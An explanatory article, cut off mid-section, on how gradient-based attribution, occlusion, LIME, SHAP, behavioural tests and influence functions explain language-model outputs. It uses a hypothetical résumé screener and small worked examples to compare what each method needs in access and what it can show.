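# Gradient-based explanation and black-box testing of language models, and the limits of local explanations

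## What each method needs to see and what it can answer

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. No programmer wrote the rules it follows. They are encoded in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and people can't read them directly. Anyone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer therefore has to investigate afterwards, and there are two broad ways to try. An investigator can compute an explanation of a single output, often from gradients, which requires access to those numbers. Or the investigator can send the model many inputs and compare the outputs, which requires little more than an account with the company that runs it.

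What an investigator can establish with either approach depends on what they can see and on whether the question is about one answer or the model's general behaviour. These two factors are separate, though easy to confuse. Several of the best-known explanation methods don't fit the pattern of looking inside a model to explain single answers and testing it from outside to measure overall behaviour.

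### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. Strictly, the unit is the token, a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy comes to 27 tokens. In the textbook's running example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the probability of "the" is now 0.77. The same loop produces a chatbot's answer, because an answer is a likely continuation of a text that ends in a question.

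The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which multiply them by numbers called weights. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. During training, the model predicts the next token in existing texts, over trillions of tokens, and after each error the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable.

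To know which way to shift the weights, the program needs a gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output or error changes as a weight or an input value changes slightly. The chapter *Neural Networks*, from an earlier draft of the same textbook, works through a small formula, L = c(a + 2b), with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, so that L = −10. Raising a by 0.01 changes L to −10.02, so the gradient with respect to a is −2. For b it is −4 and for c it is 5. Backpropagation finds all of these in one pass, without changing any of the values. It works backwards from L, multiplying at each step by the rate at which that step's result changes with its input. The path from b to L runs through a doubling (rate 2), an addition (rate 1) and a multiplication by c (rate −2), so the gradient is 2 × 1 × −2 = −4. The same procedure works in a network with billions of weights, but the pass is longer.

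The small calculation also shows why computing a gradient requires the weights. One of its factors is the value of c. In a language model, the weights take the place of c, so someone who sees only the inputs and outputs does not have the factors to multiply.

With a formula this simple, an outsider could estimate the gradient by changing b a little, running the formula again and dividing the change in output by the change in b. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) explains why this works badly for language models. Text comes in discrete tokens, and no word lies a hundredth of the way from "Anna" to "Ahmed". The output is also random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. And queries can't change the model's weights, so an outsider can't estimate the gradients that concern training.

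### Three questions about a résumé screener

Suppose an employer gives a language model a job description and a résumé, and instructs it to answer yes or no to whether the company should interview the applicant. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The example is convenient because the answer is a single token, so the decision depends on two probabilities, say 0.62 for yes and 0.36 for no, with the remainder spread over other tokens. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model they did not build, could ask at least three questions about this decision.

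A rejected applicant would probably want to know which words in the résumé drove the answer. Input attribution scores each token or passage by its contribution to the output. Gradient attribution computes these scores from how sharply the output changes in response to small changes in each token's embedding. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also describes methods that don't need gradients. Occlusion removes or masks a word and measures how much the output changes. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the résumé and fits a simple, readable formula to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory to average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words being present or absent.

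If the screener marks down gaps in employment, it presumably learned to do so from its training data, and the developer who has to repair it needs to know which texts were responsible. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how an output would change if the developer had removed a training example or given it more weight. The estimate replaces the direct experiment of retraining the model without that example. The calculation combines the gradient of the answer with the gradient of the error on each training text, so it needs both the model's weights and the training data.

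A regulator is likely to ask whether the screener treats groups of applicants differently. A behavioural test can address this using only the screener's outputs on chosen inputs. In a paired test, the inputs in each pair differ in only one detail. The auditor might submit a thousand résumés twice, changing only the name at the top, and compare the share of yes answers. The difference in rates doesn't explain why any individual applicant got a yes or a no.

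Attributions and influence scores can both be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose an attribution ranks "six years of Python" as the most important phrase, which a recruiter would find sensible. If deleting the phrase leaves the answer unchanged but changing the surname flips it, the explanation is false. It lacks faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what determines the model's output. Casper and colleagues quote a report from the US standards agency NIST that sets the same requirement, that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that explanations computed after training may not follow the true rationale of a prediction. Checking an explanation directly requires independent knowledge of what the model relied on, which auditors seldom have outside an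 experiment built to supply it.

Behavioural tests avoid this problem because they make no claim about what happens inside the model, but they can miss faults that the chosen inputs don't trigger. In the lecture *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (2026), Mueller shows students a classifier that correctly labels the film review "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. The classifier only checks for a short list of keywords and answers "positive" when it finds none. It would also label "not great at all" as positive, but someone who had tested only the first two sentences would have no reason to suspect this.

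### Levels of access

These methods use four kinds of access. Black-box access, the most limited, means sending inputs and reading outputs. Some services also return the probabilities of the output tokens, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). White-box access means reading and computing with the model's weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate values it calculates while producing an output). Access to training data is separate, since a company can release a model's weights without the texts used to train it.

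Authors define the levels of access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class log-probabilities as "grey-box" access and treat training data as information about the model, outside the scale of access to the model. Casper and colleagues also put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access. Mumuni and Mumuni follow an older, looser usage that calls any deep neural network a "black box" because people cannot follow its decisions, so a model can be a black box even to someone who has all its weights.

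Probabilities may look like a small addition to plain outputs, but they change what a test costs. With log-probabilities the auditor reads off the screener's 0.62 from one run. Without them the auditor has to run the same résumé repeatedly and count, and after 100 runs the estimate still has a standard error of about five percentage points. Suppose removing a word lowers the true figure from 0.62 to 0.60. To see that change at two standard errors takes nearly 5,000 runs of each version. (If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, one reading no longer settles the matter, because the final probability depends on whichever reasoning it happened to produce.)

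Many services don't return log-probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that of the three big proprietary families, only OpenAI's GPT models still did, in tests up to GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude never had, and Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but no longer did at 3.1 Pro. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many providers, and reports that 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities. These providers returned between 5 and 20 values, which is usually enough for a yes-or-no question.

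A developer examining its own model can have all four kinds of access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights, and compute gradient attributions on it, but they can compute influence functions only if the maker has also published the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators of leading models had only black-box access. How much access they should have is disputed. If the employer's screener runs on a closed model, an outside auditor can use occlusion, LIME, SHAP and behavioural tests, but only the developer can compute gradients and influence functions.

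### One answer or a population of applicants

A local explanation explains one output on one input and is valid at most for similar inputs. A general claim covers what the model does across the whole range of inputs it will receive. Mumuni and Mumuni list this difference in scope separately from whether a method needs access to the model's internals. The methods support this distinction, since knowing a method's scope does not tell you whether it needs that access, or vice versa.

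| Method | Concerns | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | One output | Outputs (probabilities make it cheaper) |
| Gradient attribution | One output | Weights and gradients |
| Influence functions | One output | Weights, gradients and training data |
| Behavioural tests, including paired tests | Many inputs together | Outputs |
| Probing | Many inputs together | Weights and activations |

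Probing, in the last row, means training a small classifier to detect a property from the model's activations, such as whether the applicant is a woman. Zhao and colleagues count it among the techniques used mostly for general explanations. According to *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025), such explanations are rare for models that generate text because inputs and outputs vary too much for one explanation to cover them all.

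An audit nearly always needs the general claim. Whether a screener discriminates depends on its rates over all applicants, and explanations of single answers can be entirely faithful and still mislead about those rates. For example, a model might give strong applicants a 0.97 probability of yes and weak ones 0.02, whatever their names, but give borderline applicants 0.55 under one set of names and 0.40 under another. If one applicant in five is borderline, the two groups' overall rates differ by three percentage points. An attribution computed on a strong applicant's résumé would correctly give the name a score of about zero, because the name made no difference for that applicant. An auditor who concluded from this that the model ignores names would be wrong, and the explanation would contain no sign of the error.

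A gradient gives the slope of a curve at one point, and curves that share a height and slope at that point can differ in almost any way elsewhere. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalises this intuition in theorems, though for models that work on tables of numbers and not for language models. The neighbourhood in which a local explanation holds may also be small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that attribution scores for tokens can be unstable under paraphrase, so rewording a line of the résumé without changing its meaning might reorder the list of important words.

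An auditor could average attributions over ten thousand résumés to reach a general claim, but that claim would depend on the sample being representative and on each attribution being faithful. For the narrow question of whether names change the decision, a behavioural test that compares the model's answers directly needs only a representative sample.

Behavioural tests are also limited, because no sample covers much of what a language model could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 2,500 possible texts of 500 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no screener will ever receive but, as Casper and colleagues object, testers still have to choose which inputs to try, and their choices affect the result. A test that varied first names might miss a penalty attached to a postcode.

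Local explanations can help with that choice. The black-box method of Rauba and colleagues replaces one token of a prompt with its closest neighbours in meaning. It then draws many answers to the original and to each altered version, and checks whether answers differ between versions by more than they differ among repeated runs of the original. In one example request for legal advice, the answers depended mainly on the alleged crime, as one would hope, but in another they were sensitive to the person's name, which had no bearing on the advice. Rauba and colleagues present this as a reason to investigate further, which seems right. One prompt cannot show how often names matter or whom the effect disfavours, but it suggests which detail a paired test should vary.

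## How input attribution works, with and without gradients

Standard input attribution methods define "contribution" differently, so they often give the same input word different scores. The differences are easy to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a résumé screener accepts any résumé that contains "Python" or "SQL". Let a be 1 if "Python" is present and 0 if not, and let b do the same for "SQL". The formula f = a + b − ab equals 1 (accept) when at least one of the words is present and 0 (reject) when neither is. It also has values in between, which the gradient methods need. We can think of a as scaling the embedding of "Python", from all zeros at a = 0 to its full value at a = 1. A stricter screener accepts a résumé only if both words are present, and its formula is f = ab. The applicant lists both, so both screeners accept the résumé.

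### Gradients at one point and along a path

For the simplest gradient method, Zhao and colleagues write the score of word j as

s_j = ∂f/∂x_j

where x_j is the word's embedding. An embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the result is a list of the same length, and the investigator has to reduce it to one score, for example by taking its overall size. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the list by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. This estimates how far the output would fall if the word faded to nothing and the output kept changing at its present rate. Both methods are cheap for anyone who has the weights, since one forward and one backward pass score every word at once.

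In the OR screener, the gradient for "Python" is 1 − b, which is 0 because "SQL" is also present. "SQL" gets 0 for the same reason. Multiplying by the input changes nothing, since a and b are both 1. So the only two words that could have produced the yes both score zero. In the AND screener, the gradient for "Python" is b, which is 1, and "SQL" also scores 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat zeros of this kind as a basic defect. Their example has a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline (a reference input such as an empty text), moves in a straight line to the actual input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

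IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the single-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. For the screeners, both words fade in together along the line from the empty text, so a = b = α. The gradient for "Python" is 1 − α in the OR screener and α in the AND screener. Both gradients average 1/2 along the path, so each word scores 1/2 in both screeners.

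Integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output on the input and on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that SHAP has it too, and proves limits on such methods. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, because programs approximate the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires one gradient computation. If the scores don't add up to the difference, more steps are needed. The scores can add up even if the baseline was poorly chosen.

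Paths other than the straight line also give complete scores. For example, a path that fades in "Python" completely before starting on "SQL" gives "Python" 1 and "SQL" 0 in the OR screener. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. The straight-line method is older than its use on neural networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it is the Aumann-Shapley rule, which economists use to divide a project's cost among its participants.

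### Deleting words, fitting formulas and averaging over orders

Occlusion, which needs no gradients, scores a word by the drop in output without it:

score_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Occlusion takes 601 runs for a 600-word résumé, one for the full text and one for each deleted word. In the OR screener, deleting either "Python" or "SQL" leaves the other, so the answer stays yes and each word scores 0. In the AND screener, deleting either word turns the yes into a no, so each scores 1. Occlusion is not complete, because its scores don't always add up to the change in output from the empty text. That change is 1 in both screeners, but the scores add up to 0 in the OR screener and 2 in the AND screener.

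LIME changes many words at once. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, each altered copy of the text lacks a random set of words, and the fitted formula g is linear, with one coefficient per word. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as a copy gets further from the original text, where D is a distance and the user sets the width σ. A cap on the number of words in the formula keeps it readable. The coefficients are the scores, and the cost is the number of copies, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 5,000 in a timing test.

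In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME's scores showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This gave them reason to suspect the classifier, and they confirmed the problem by counting words in the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

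If LIME gives all four possible copies of the two-word résumé equal weight, the coefficient of "Python" is the average output with the word minus the average without it. That is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the OR screener and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 for the AND screener. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a similar interpretation of LIME in general for large widths, where a word scores high when the average output with it is well above the typical output.

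The scores depend heavily on the width, however. Suppose the width gives the original résumé weight 1, the two copies with one word missing weight 1/2 each, and the empty copy weight 1/10. Each word's score is then 0.2 in the OR screener and 0.8 in the AND screener. As the weight of the empty copy approaches zero, the scores approach 0 and 1, the same scores that occlusion gives. Two auditors who run LIME correctly on the same résumé can therefore report quite different scores if they use different widths.

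The game-theory method behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to text, imagine adding the words to an empty résumé one at a time and crediting each word with the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value is a word's average credit over all possible orders of arrival. As a sum over the sets S of other words that could already be there, with n words in total, it is

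φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

In the OR screener, the first word to arrive gets credit 1 and the other gets 0, while in the AND screener the second word gets the 1. Averaged over both orders, each word gets 1/2 in either screener. Each order is also a path of the kind integrated gradients could have used, changing one word at a time. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) accordingly describes the Shapley method as the expected result of a random walk along the edges of a cube from baseline to input.

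Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and justified its use of Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a constant plus one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- The constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
- A feature missing from the input scores zero.
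- If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every context, its score does not fall.

LIME with its usual weights breaks at least one of these. The equally weighted fit to the OR screener is 1/4 + a/2 + b/2, which gives 1.25 for the full résumé, but the model's output is 1.

The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so in practice programs approximate. They can sample random orders, at about one run per word for each order, or use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with different weights. A copy that keeps k of n words has weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the formula to be exact on both. The coefficients are then Shapley values.

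A theorem by Guillermo Owen explains why integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the two screeners. If "Python" is present with probability a and "SQL" with probability b, independently, then the probability that at least one is present is a + b − ab, and the probability that both are is ab. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem, which says that for functions built this way, the Shapley value equals the integral of the gradient along the diagonal, where all the probabilities rise together. Real networks do not have to behave like this between the empty text and the full one, so the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assign everything to x₁, because the smaller input sets the output,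 while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

| Method | Access | Cost for n words | Each word, OR | Each word, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 such passes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
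| Occlusion | Outputs | n + 1 runs | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | Outputs | Set by the user, often 1,000 to 5,000 runs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, exact | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An applicant who learns that "Python" and "SQL" each contributed one half can't tell which screener assessed the résumé. Dropping one of the words would have lost the interview under the AND screener but made no difference under the OR screener. Using the screener's weights to compute integrated gradients doesn't help, because the scores are the same as those from the two output-only methods. Occlusion and the plain gradient do distinguish the screeners, but they give both words a score of zero under the OR screener, even though it would reject a résumé with neither word. Résumés tend to repeat their strong points, so such zeros may often occur with real screeners.

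A single number for the pair of words would resolve the ambiguity. The quantity f(both) − f(Python only) − f(SQL only) + f(neither) is −1 for the OR screener and +1 for the AND screener. But a 600-word résumé has 179,700 pairs of words, and larger groups can interact too. *JoPA* (2025) therefore treats attribution as a search for the combination of prompt parts that jointly produces the answer, and uses a randomised algorithm because there are too many combinations to try them all.

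### Difficulties peculiar to text

Integrated gradients are easiest to justify for images, where black is a natural baseline and the partly faded versions of a picture are still pictures. In text, the straight line from the baseline to the embedding of a word such as "Python" passes through points that aren't the embedding of any word and did not occur in training. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input either. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. Zhao and colleagues report that the straight line fits the discrete space of words poorly and that several groups have built variants for language models.

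Output-only methods avoid impossible embeddings but produce strange sentences. "Managed a team of twelve" without "team" is text few people would write, and the model's output for it may reveal little about how it processed the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe this as a problem of inputs outside the training distribution. A model's confidence isn't a reliable warning, since Zhao and colleagues note that it can remain high when the remaining words are nonsense. The problem affects LIME and SHAP more than occlusion because many of their copies lack half of the words or more.

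Instead of deleting a word, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages over every token that could replace it, weighting each by how probable the model considers it in that context. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability given the full prompt to its probability when that one token is unknown. This approach keeps the altered prompts close to natural text, but the average has a term for every token in the vocabulary. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are easy to obtain only for a model that the auditor runs locally.

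The baseline also determines what the scores mean. Suppose the auditor compares the applicant's résumé with one that lists "SQL" but not "Python", instead of an empty text. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then give "Python" 0 in the OR screener and 1 in the AND screener, and give "SQL" 0 in both. None of these scores is wrong. The empty text is the right baseline for someone who asks why the screener accepted the résumé rather than returning its output for a blank page. A rejected applicant would more likely want a comparison with someone who got an interview. Zhao and colleagues find no clear criteria for choosing a baseline, so attribution scores are hard to interpret if the report omits it.

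A language model's prompt contains the employer's instruction and the job description as well as the résumé. If the baseline blanks out the instruction too, the model no longer has a task and may not answer yes or no. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly kept part of the input in the baseline for their translation example, where they set every embedding to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the text.

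### Attributing generated text one token at a time

The methods above explain a single number, such as the score of the screener's one-token answer. If the screener writes a paragraph of reasons instead, one option is to explain the score of each output token in turn. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for the translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, and found "und" mostly attributed to "and" and "Morgen" to "morning". A 200-token answer would produce 200 sets of attributions and, at 100 steps per set, require 20,000 gradient computations. Earlier parts of the answer are also inputs to later parts, so once the model has written "No", the words that follow may depend more on that "No" than on anything in the résumé.

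Two recent methods work in this token-by-token way on decoder-only models, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Both rely on attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. At each layer, every earlier token supplies a list of numbers, called a value, and the position about to produce the next token takes a weighted sum of these lists.

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce, computes the gradient of the next token's score with respect to each entry of that weighted sum. This shows which entries push the score up and by how much. The contribution of token i at a layer is then

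H_i = max(0, Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

where w_c is the gradient for entry c, v_ic is that entry of token i's value, and λ_i is the weight on token i. The method adds up the contributions over a chosen set of layers and repeats the process for every generated token. It needs no runs on altered text, so it never meets the problem of unnatural sentences. There are two costs. The max discards negative contributions, so at each layer a word that counted against the answer looks the same as one that played no part. And because the model's own attention weights concentrate on a few tokens, Huang and Chan substitute a flatter measure of how well tokens match, so the λ in the score is no longer the weight with which the model computed its output.

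HETA, from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, addresses the flat stretches where gradients vanish. Its score is a product,

Attr_i = M_i × (βS_i + γI_i)

where the user sets β and γ. M_i is token i's share of the attention-weighted flow that ends at the target token. S_i measures curvature using the Hessian, here the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the input embeddings. That matrix is far too large to write out, so the program estimates the part belonging to each token by multiplying it with random vectors. I_i is the change in the next-token probabilities when the program masks the token, which is a form of occlusion. Each prompt token therefore costs several Hessian products and one extra run.

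Curvature reveals some influence that a gradient misses, such as when the slope is zero at one point but not just beside it. However, it does not help with the OR screener. When "SQL" is present, f equals 1 whatever the value of a, so f has no slope or curvature with respect to "Python" alone, and masking "Python" does not change f. The curvature term of Pramanik and colleagues covers each token separately, so HETA would give both words zero, as occlusion does.

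### Turning a whole answer into a number

An auditor with only black-box access can score the answer as a whole. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that does this with functions called scalarizers. If the service returns the necessary probabilities, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens given the altered prompt. If the service returns only text, MExGen generates a new answer from the altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original. Occlusion and variants of LIME and SHAP then work as before, using either score.

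The choice of scalarizer changes the scores. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the log-probability produced clearly different rankings from the text-only measures, and they recommend it where it is available. In an audit, a measure of general similarity might change little when the decision reverses, because "The applicant meets the requirements" and "The applicant does not meet the requirements" share nearly all of their words. One of MExGen's scalarizers would suit this case better because it uses a separate model to check whether one answer logically follows from the other.

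MExGen also reduces the number of runs by scoring sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its LIME variant makes perhaps ten altered copies per unit of text and changes only a few units in each, which keeps the copies close to the original. For a résumé with 40 sentences of 15 words, scoring the sentences takes 400 runs. Splitting the top three into words leaves 82 units (45 words and 37 whole sentences), which take another 820 runs. The total is 1,220 runs, compared with 6,000 for scoring all 600 words directly. However, this approach can miss an important word in a sentence that scores low overall.

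A similarity score from one new answer can't distinguish the effect of a changed word from the ordinary randomness of sampling. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), the method of Rauba and colleagues that compares repeated answers to the original prompt with repeated answers to a reworded one, handles this with a statistical test. In their implementation GPT-4 supplies synonyms for a word, and the model under study answers each version of the prompt 40 times. Another model converts every answer into an embedding. The test statistic, called the energy distance, is

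E = 2 × d(original, altered) − d(original, original) − d(altered, altered)

where d is the average distance between answers from the two groups. It is near zero when the altered prompt produces the same spread of answers as the original. To judge whether a given value could be chance, the program shuffles the answers between the groups 500 times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

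With three synonyms per word, a 300-word résumé requires 36,000 answers to altered prompts. If an auditor tests 300 words with one synonym each at the usual 5% level, about 15 will appear significant by chance. DBSA also changes only one word at a time, so it would detect no effect in the OR screener.

### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Cost is the main practical obstacle for the output-only methods. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 examples with LIME, at 1,000 runs each, would cost more than $100 on GPT-4o. They propose computing the explanations on a small, cheap model and applying them to the expensive one if two checks pass. The first check, done for each kind of task, uses up to 50 inputs to test statistically whether the cheap model's explanations predict the expensive model's responses to altered text at least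 90% as well as the expensive model's own explanations do. The second, done for each new input, is that both models give the same answer. Using a small Qwen model in place of GPT-4o cut the cost of LIME about tenfold on film-review sentiment and about fivefold on exam questions.

Whether different models rely on the same words is an open question. Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt by influence and found a correlation of only 0.14 between the rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result on proxies. In Rauba and colleagues' medical example, even the five most influential words had no statistically significant effect, and rankings of words that hardly matter are mostly noise. Liu and colleagues also tested only tasks with short answers and excluded inputs on which the models disagree.

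Their check on each input is weak by itself. Both screeners accept the applicant whose résumé has both words, so the AND screener would pass as a proxy for the OR screener on this résumé. The test for the whole task would catch the difference if enough of its altered résumés contained only one of the words. It would be less likely to catch a rare quirk, such as a penalty for one surname that the expensive model learned from its training data. Auditors are often looking for such quirks, and there is no particular reason to expect a different model to share them.

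Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, build the substitute from the target model's own answers. They train one network to distinguish genuine prompt-answer pairs from mismatched ones, and use it to train a second that picks out the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the answer. Once trained, the system needs no further runs of the target model. However, it learns mainly from which sentences occur together. If nearly every résumé in the training set that mentions Python also mentions SQL, those pairs contain little evidence about which of the two the screener used. Rezaee and colleagues therefore describe their attributions as observational rather than causal. An auditor who wanted to know whether "Python" in particular affected the answer would still have to delete the word and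 run the screener again.

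## How influence functions trace an output to training data

A developer who wants to know which texts led the screener to penalise employment gaps could delete one text, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the answer changes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) starts from this counterfactual. Testing every text in a corpus of n texts this way would take n retrainings. Pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) is expensive to do even once, as *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) points out. Influence functions avoid retraining by working from the finished model.

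### Deriving the formula

Take a model with a single weight θ, and let L(z, θ) be its loss, or error, on training text z. For a language model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the text, so an answer with probability 0.62 has a loss of 0.48. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all n texts:

R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(z_i, θ)

If one text z is given extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead of R(θ). Setting ε = 0 gives the original training, while ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as deleting z from the training data.

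At the lowest point of a curve the slope is zero, so the trained weight satisfies

R′(θ) + ε L′(z, θ) = 0

If ε changes, θ has to change with it to keep the left side at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives

R″(θ) × dθ/dε + L′(z, θ) = 0

A further term, ε L″(z, θ) × dθ/dε, is zero at ε = 0, so dθ/dε = −L′(z, θ) / R″(θ). The numerator is the negative slope of the loss on text z, which gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the weight. The denominator is the curvature of the average loss over the training data, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the weight moves away from its trained value.

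The developer wants to know about a particular output, the query q, such as one résumé together with the screener's "no". By the chain rule, the loss on q changes at the rate L′(q, θ) × dθ/dε. Multiplying by −1/n, for deletion, gives

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) × L′(q, θ) × L′(z, θ) / R″(θ)

With p weights, each first derivative becomes a gradient, a list of p numbers. The curvature becomes the Hessian H, a table of p × p second derivatives, one for each pair of weights. Instead of dividing by the curvature, we multiply by the inverse of this matrix:

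change in query loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The product is a single number. In this form, also derived in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a positive score means that deleting the text would raise the loss on the answer, so the text supported the answer. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to added weight, which reverses the sign, so a positive score marks a harmful text in the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025). *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives supporting texts positive scores but rescales the scores over the whole training set, so each score shows only how far a text stands out from the rest. To interpret a ranked list of influential texts, a reader needs to know which convention it uses.

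The formula is much older than large neural networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues trace it to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Koh and Liang, who made the calculation practical for machine learning, also credit Jaeckel (1972) and Cook (1977), and mention that one of the early experiments had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

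One of Koh and Liang's cases resembles the developer's problem. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using data on about 20,000 patients. They had removed children from the training data until only four remained, three of whom had returned. The model misjudged many children in the test set. Inspecting its weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misjudged child. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

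### Four numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ that should be close to all of them. If the loss on each example z is ½(θ − z)², the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. The first derivative of the loss is θ − z and the second derivative is 1 for every example, so the Hessian is 1.

The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift θ by (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 2.

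If the query is 3, its gradient is 4 − 3 = 1, and the predicted change in its loss is 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5. The true change is 0, because θ moves from one unit above 3 to one unit below it, and the loss is ½ in both cases. The predicted change is also impossible, because it would take the loss to −1, and half a square can't be negative.

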